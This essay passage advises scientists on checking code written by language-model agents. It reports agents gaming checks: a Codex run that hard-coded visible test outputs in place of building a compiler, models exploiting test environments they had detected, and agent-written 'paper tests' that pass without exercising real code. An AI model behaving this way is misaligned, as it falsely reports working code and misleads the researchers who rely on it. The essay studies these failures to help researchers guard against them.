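Tests detect fewer faults when models write them from faulty code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study in which the share of faults detected fell from 25% to about 14%. Hamidi and colleagues instead gave the model only the task description and the inputs, without the code. Detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and in the best case from 1% to 28.6%. But it improved with only one of their three ways of selecting tests, and most faults still went undetected.

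These studies mostly used small models and selected difficult faults, so current agents should do better on ordinary code. But even a better model has no access to a rule that the researcher never stated.

Researchers can avoid this problem by writing down the expected results before they see the code or its output. The model can still suggest test inputs, which it does fairly well. Tests written in advance worked well in Zietsman's small experiments, and they also remove the temptation to justify a count of two after seeing it.

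### Code that passes without doing the task

Correct expected results do not help if the agent writes code that merely reproduces them. A program could pass the patient test by checking for those six scores and returning four, without counting any patients.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and visible tests, and kept other tests hidden. In an extreme case, OpenAI's Codex was asked to write a C compiler and instead stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the system around the agent kept the version with the higher visible score.

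Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, agents built parts that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test of its individual features but only 35% of the hidden tests that combined them. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden scores "reward hacking", but much of it looks more like unfinished work. Either way, a researcher's script can pass its tests and then fail on the real data.

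The gap was larger for bigger programs. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Adding visible tests that combined features did not reliably help. It reduced the gap for the database from 35 points to 9, but increased it for the compiler by 25 points.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that even leading coding models tend to look for the answers to hard problems instead of working them out. Some exploited the test environment even after detecting that they were in one.

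Researchers can keep some of their hand-worked cases hidden from the agent, outside any folder it can open, so that it can't write code specifically for them. The hidden cases should combine features that the visible ones test separately, for example a patient who scores exactly 70 and also has a duplicate record. If the code fails a hidden case and the researcher pastes that case into the chat, the agent can write code to fit it, so the next check needs a new case.

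## What should researchers check before relying on generated code?

The nine steps below follow the order of the work. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole, and some steps have stronger support than others. In the last column, "experiment" means researchers compared conditions or planted known faults, "observation" means they recorded errors in code or papers, and "expert opinion" means the advice comes from experience.

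| Step | Failure it addresses | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the question, population, units and expected results | Wrong population, wrong units, unstated conventions | Experiment |
| 2. Ask for small pieces | Errors that get lost in long code | Observation |
| 3. Run the code in isolation, without secrets | Deleted files, leaked passwords and data | Expert opinion |
| 4. Verify every package | Invented or malicious packages | Experiment, on how often models invent names |
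| 5. Test against answers worked out in advance | Wrong calculations that run normally | Experiment |
| 6. Read the lines on which the conclusion depends | Code that departs from the plan | Observation |
| 7. Get an AI review and a second person's review | Errors the researcher overlooked | Experiment, mostly on ordinary software |
| 8. Trace each reported number to a logged run | Papers that misreport their code | Observation |
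| 9. Archive the code, prompts and model version | Results that nobody can trace or repeat | Expert opinion |

### Before asking for code

Before asking an LLM whether night-shift workers sleep less than day workers of the same age, a researcher could write this note:

```
Population:   employed, aged 18 to 65, one record per person
              expected count: 4,180
Night shift:  at least half of last month's shifts ended after midnight
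Sleep:        hours per day (the survey files record minutes)
Missing:      a sleep value of 999 means "no answer"; leave these people out
Method:       linear regression of sleep on shift type and age
Expected:     night workers sleep between 2 hours less and half an hour more
```

The expected count can come from the survey's documentation or from filtering the original file in a spreadsheet. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) similarly advises researchers to work out the inputs, expected outputs and awkward cases before asking for any code.

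In the eye-disease study, a detailed plan prevented most of the errors in choosing eyes but not the unwanted adjustment for injections. Researchers can therefore also use the note as a checklist for the finished code.

Researchers who write down an expected result may stop looking for bugs once the code produces it, so the later steps should be the same whatever the result.

### Building the code in pieces

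The researcher can ask for the code that loads the data, look at the table it produces, and only then ask for the code that filters it. Each piece is short enough to read, and a wrong count appears next to the code that caused it.

Models also seem to work better in short sessions. *Ten simple rules for effective use of generative AI for code development* (King, Abowd and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that used AI to build an index of how well places withstand wildfires. In long sessions with shifting goals, the model started suggesting fixes that ignored its earlier output. Starting again with a brief summary of past decisions restored the quality. Bhave and colleagues saw their agents neglect the project's written rules as sessions grew longer. For rules that matter, they recommend an automatic check whenever someone saves a change to the project's history, because it runs even if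 the agent neglects the rule.

Bridgeford and colleagues recommend running agents in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files and software, and saving a working version before the agent changes anything. The wildfire team needed a shared cluster and could not isolate its agents completely, so it limited them to the project's folders and blocked access to home directories and stored passwords. King and colleagues stress that the computer system should enforce such limits, because a model may not follow an instruction to stay out of a folder.

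Before installing a package, researchers should check its name against the installation page on the project's own website. Nobody has measured how many bad installations this check prevents.

### Testing and reading

For the sleep study, a good small test might have six made-up people, including one aged exactly 65, one with a sleep value of 999 and one with two records. The researcher works out the right answer by hand and keeps a few other cases where the agent can't see them. To test the regression, the researcher uses a larger simulated dataset with a planted difference of half an hour.

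Tests written by the agent also need checking. Bridgeford and colleagues warn of "paper tests", in which the agent uses made-up values or dummy functions so that the test passes without exercising the real code. Researchers can expose these by breaking the program on purpose. If they change "65 or younger" to "younger than 65" and every test still passes, none of the tests checks how the program handles someone who is exactly 65. Bridgeford and colleagues also suggest adding a test for each bug found, so that the same bug can't return unnoticed.

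The researcher should next check the filters, the merges, the treatment of missing values, the conversion from minutes to hours, the definition of a night shift and the regression formula, because these lines determine the result. They might take up 30 lines of a 250-line script. For each line of the note, the researcher should find the line of code that carries it out. This check would have exposed the unwanted injection count in the eye study. It is unknown how many errors such selective reading catches in general, and an error in one of the other 220 lines can still matter.

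The researcher should finish reading before looking at an AI review, because people tend to focus on what the AI has flagged. The AI reviewer should receive the note as well as the code, run the script on a small sample, and give a specific input that triggers each fault it reports.

Finding a second person to check the code is harder. The Code Check Guide Collective, a group that writes advice on checking research code, lists some reasons: people lack time or expertise, feel embarrassed about their code, and gain little in their careers from catching errors. A small, specific request is easier to agree to. A colleague could run the script on another computer, count the night workers in the original file without using the script, and read the 30 decisive lines. In machine learning, this review should happen before anyone evaluates a model on the test data, because seeing the score can bias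 later corrections.

### From the result to the paper

The safest way to get a number into a paper is to have the script write it, with a label, to a results file and then copy it from there. The file should record which version of the script ran, on which data and when. Someone should then check that each number in the text has the right label as well as the right value, because numbers in AI-written papers often come from a real run of the wrong experiment. The reviewer's checklist in The Turing Way, an online handbook on reproducible research, includes the question of how easy it was to link the code to each plot and reported result.

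The archive should contain the code, the package versions, the prompts and the exact name of the model. The code matters most because the same prompt can produce a different analysis next time.

Chat histories can disappear, so King and colleagues recommend recording important decisions in the project's files, and suggest that the AI can help write this record. But Bhave and colleagues, who kept complete logs of their agents' sessions, found that AI-written summaries of the logs shortened or obscured how the agents had made their decisions. It is better for researchers to keep the full log and write their own record of the few decisions that matter. The log may contain anything the agent printed, including passwords and patient records, so researchers should inspect it before sharing it.

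### Matching the effort to the stakes

Let *p* be the chance that a check finds an error that would otherwise survive, *L* the hours that the error would cost, and *c* the hours that the check takes. The check is worth doing if

*p* × *L* > *c*

A one-hour check with a 2% chance of finding such an error is worthwhile if the error would waste more than 50 hours. Researchers can only guess the chance of finding an error (*p*) and the hours it would waste (*L*), but a rough guess is often enough. *L* should include other people's time, which can be very large if a faulty paper is cited as widely as Chang's were.

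Before planning the sleep analysis, the researcher makes a throwaway plot to see how sleep varies with age. An error would probably waste a few minutes, so it is enough to check the package names, keep secrets out of the script, make sure the number of points and the units are right, and compare two or three points with the original file. Bridgeford and colleagues exclude one-off scripts from their rules. Edmunds, in *Responsible use of AI in research software*, a guide from the UK's Software Sustainability Institute, notes that developers increasingly keep less reliable generated code for personal or low-stakes projects.

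A plotting script can become part of the analysis without anyone noticing. If a researcher decides, after seeing a plot, to exclude everyone who reports less than three hours of sleep, the script that made the plot needs the same checks as the rest of the analysis code.

The main analysis of a paper calls for all nine steps. Suppose the script reports 4,102 people instead of the expected 4,180. The counts after each step of the script show that 78 people disappear when it merges two files. One file stores identification numbers as text, with leading zeros, and the other stores them as ordinary numbers, so "00417" doesn't match 417. The regression would still have run without those people. Once the researcher fixes the mismatch, the count is right and the script recovers the planted half-hour. The researcher then tries a second reasonable definition of night work to see whether the conclusion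 depends on the first.

Software that other people will use, or that handles patient data, needs safeguards in addition to the nine steps. For example, if the researcher turns the analysis into a web page where clinics upload patient records, someone who knows about security should review the page before it opens, the tests should run automatically after every change, and someone other than the author should approve each change. Someone also has to be responsible for repairs after the student who built it leaves.

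The nuclear industry offers a precedent for adding rules as the stakes rise. Bhave and colleagues work under a quality standard with about 150 software requirements. The strictest controls apply to programs that affect safety, and few or none apply to the rest.

Patient data needs protection even in a private script. For sensitive data, King and colleagues suggest having the AI write code for simulated records, then moving the code to a protected environment that the AI can't access and running it on the real records. Simulated records may lack the strange codes and duplicates of real ones, so the researcher still has to check the counts and ranges in the protected environment.

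### When a program is too long to read

A 2,000-line program takes 5 to 15 hours to read at the pace usually recommended for software reviews. Few researchers will spend that long, and the code will probably change before they finish.

Generated code may be longer than it needs to be. The agents that Bhave and colleagues used tended to overcomplicate solutions. One proposed a custom C++ component for a job that a few lines in an input file could do. The agents could find simplifications when asked, but did not reliably do so unprompted. Replacing generated code with a well-established package also leaves less code to read. Researchers should rerun every test after such a change.

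Researchers can ask the agent to move all scientific decisions, such as filters, definitions, units and formulas, into one short file that the rest of the program uses. A person then reads that whole file and searches the rest of the code for any filters and constants that belong in it.

For the remaining code, checks between stages can partly replace reading. The program saves its data after each stage, and a short separate script compares the number of rows, the totals, and the largest and smallest values with what the researcher expects. This works well for detecting people missing from the data and wrong units, but less well for detecting a subtle error in a formula.

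The strongest check for a data analysis is to recalculate the main result from the original files with a much shorter program, ideally written by a person who hasn't seen the generated code. The full program may produce 40 tables and a dozen figures, but the main comparison may need only 60 lines. A large simulation usually can't be shortened this much, so its developers have to rely on testing it with simplified cases that have known answers.

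If none of this is possible, the researcher should not base a paper's main claim on the program. Its output can still suggest an idea to test in a simpler way.

### Where published guidance disagrees

The two sets of ten rules agree on most points. Under both, researchers should understand their field, control what the AI can access, test its output and take responsibility for it. The rules differ on how well a researcher needs to program. Bridgeford and colleagues want researchers to be fluent in at least one programming language before they rely on AI, because nobody can review what they don't understand. King and colleagues expect that the ability to frame problems and direct AI systems may become more valuable than fluency.

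For the main analysis of a paper, Bridgeford and colleagues have the better case. A researcher who can't program can count patients and work out small examples by hand, but can't see that a formula includes a variable it shouldn't. The wildfire project of King and colleagues doesn't show that researchers can do without fluency, because its leader had more than ten years of professional experience, made or approved every major decision and helped review the code.

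Opinions also differ on whether AI review counts as independent. King and colleagues describe one model's review of another's code as an independent check. Bhave and colleagues follow rules under which no AI system can serve as the independent reviewer, even if it is told to be critical. Different models often make the same mistakes, so a second model is useful as an extra reviewer but is a poor substitute for a person who knows the subject.

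Both sets of rules come from their authors' experience, and neither paper tested whether researchers who follow them make fewer errors. Bridgeford and colleagues say that even with their rules, flawless interactions are the exception.

### Rules on disclosure, code and responsibility

Journals generally allow researchers to use AI for code if they disclose it and accept responsibility for the result. Springer Nature's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* asks authors to describe AI used in the research in the Methods section and add a declaration at the end. It forbids uses that are opaque or that produce results nobody can verify. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* allows AI to help make charts only if the charts come directly from the data by a reproducible method that the authors report. In January 2026, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors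 added a section on AI to its recommendations for medical journals. Funders can set their own conditions, so researchers should also read their grant terms.

A disclosure that AI was used does not show whether the code is correct, and authors may fear that it will count against them. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* examined 15 policies from ten publishers, conferences and other organisations. All ten told authors what to disclose but gave reviewers almost no guidance on how to interpret a disclosure. Only the publisher Wiley stated directly that disclosed use of AI in preparing a manuscript is not a reason to reject it.

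Rules on sharing code do more to expose errors. PLOS Biology's *Code Availability* policy covers all papers submitted since 1 January 2026. Authors must publish the code they wrote to produce their findings, including custom code that runs inside commercial software, unless a legal or ethical restriction prevents it. If the data is sensitive but the code is not, they should share the code with simulated data.

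The Journal of Open Source Software, which reviews research software, requires authors to name each AI tool and its version, say where they used it, and confirm that people reviewed and validated everything the tools generated. A false or incomplete disclosure can lead to rejection or a report to the author's institution. Wasser, Brown and colleagues drafted a similar disclosure policy for pyOpenSci, which reviews scientific Python packages.

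JOSS has also changed which software it accepts. Smith (2026) explains in *Preparing JOSS for a generative AI future* that the journal used to look for about three months of a developer's work, but this standard made less sense once AI could generate the same code in days or hours. JOSS now looks for evidence of use in research, thoughtful design and good development practice. A project that began in private needs at least six months of public history before submission. This gives users time to report problems, but it does not prove that the code is correct.

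rOpenSci's *Software Review in the Era of AI* (2026) takes a different approach. This group, which reviews scientific software, often helps authors at an early stage and saw no need to change what it accepts. Its main worry is that volunteers will end up validating code that the authors barely looked at. Authors must therefore describe how they used AI and affirm that they carefully reviewed the output. In one of the group's examples, authors who don't know the language C well say that an LLM wrote most of their C code, so the reviewers know to look closely at its tests.

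SciPy and NumPy, which are basic tools of scientific computing, hold contributors responsible for the code they submit. SciPy's *AI Policy* and NumPy's nearly identical *AI Policy* require contributors to be able to explain their code and to specify which parts AI generated. Both projects reject pull requests without this disclosure and forbid agents to submit pull requests on their own. The Carpentries, which teaches programming to researchers, also bans contributions by agents.

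scverse, a family of packages for analysing single cells, is more lenient about gaps in understanding. Its contributors may submit code they don't fully understand if they point out the doubtful parts. As a rule of thumb, reviewing a contribution should not take longer than writing it did.

Some people want stricter rules. *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy by disallowing writing code using AI* would ban AI-written code from first-time contributors. In *Generative AI policy for contributions to Biopython*, a discussion among developers of a biology package, one participant leaned towards refusing all pull requests made with generative AI, partly because they generally take more work to review.

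### Do journals' checks find errors?

The code behind a published paper may never have been read by a second person. PLOS Biology makes authors responsible for the quality of their code and lets reviewers decide whether to look at it.

There is little evidence on what an independent check would find. Ottone and Peer, in *Unintended Code Errors and Computational Reproducibility*, categorised the problems recorded in 26 reports from an established repository that tries to reproduce results before it publishes the data and code. Such reports show that a routine check can find errors that authors missed, but they come from a repository rather than a journal, and 26 are too few to show how often published papers are wrong.

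Journals' code checks focus on whether the code reproduces the paper's numbers, and a faulty script can reproduce them exactly. Authors should therefore do their own checks and not rely on a journal to find errors.

### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Writing code by hand might seem quicker than having to specify, test, read and document everything an AI tool generates. Bridgeford and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which AI tools slowed experienced software developers down, although the developers believed they were working faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, which were much weaker than today's, but it shows that people can misjudge how much time they save.

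The tritium project's developers, by contrast, estimate that an agent cut several days' work to about 6 hours, even though the developer who used it knew little about the particular physical model and an experienced contributor had done the earlier work. They did not report how much of the 6 hours went into checking, or how long the independent reviewers needed. They found that the review work grew with the amount of code, inputs and documentation that the agents produced.

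Some checks take little time or money. In CRBugBench, a review by the best model took minutes and cost about three dollars. At the recommended pace, reading a 250-line script takes roughly 40 minutes to two hours. Simulating data, getting a colleague's help and tracing the numbers might bring the total for the sleep study to a day or two, though nobody has timed the full procedure.

Researchers would need to spend much of that time on checks even if they wrote the code themselves. Hatton's seismic packages and Chang's sign error show that human-written code also needs tests, a second reader and a record of each result. A fair comparison counts only the checks that AI adds, such as looking for invented packages and reading code that the researcher would otherwise have written and already understood. AI can also speed up some of the checking, for instance by suggesting awkward test cases or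 plotting the data after each step.

For some tasks, the objection that using an LLM and checking its code takes too long is right. If a researcher could write ten familiar lines in five minutes, explaining the task to an LLM and checking its answer may well take longer. The same is true of a long program in an unfamiliar field, where the researcher would have to learn the method before judging the code. In that case, the time is better spent learning the method or finding a collaborator who knows it.
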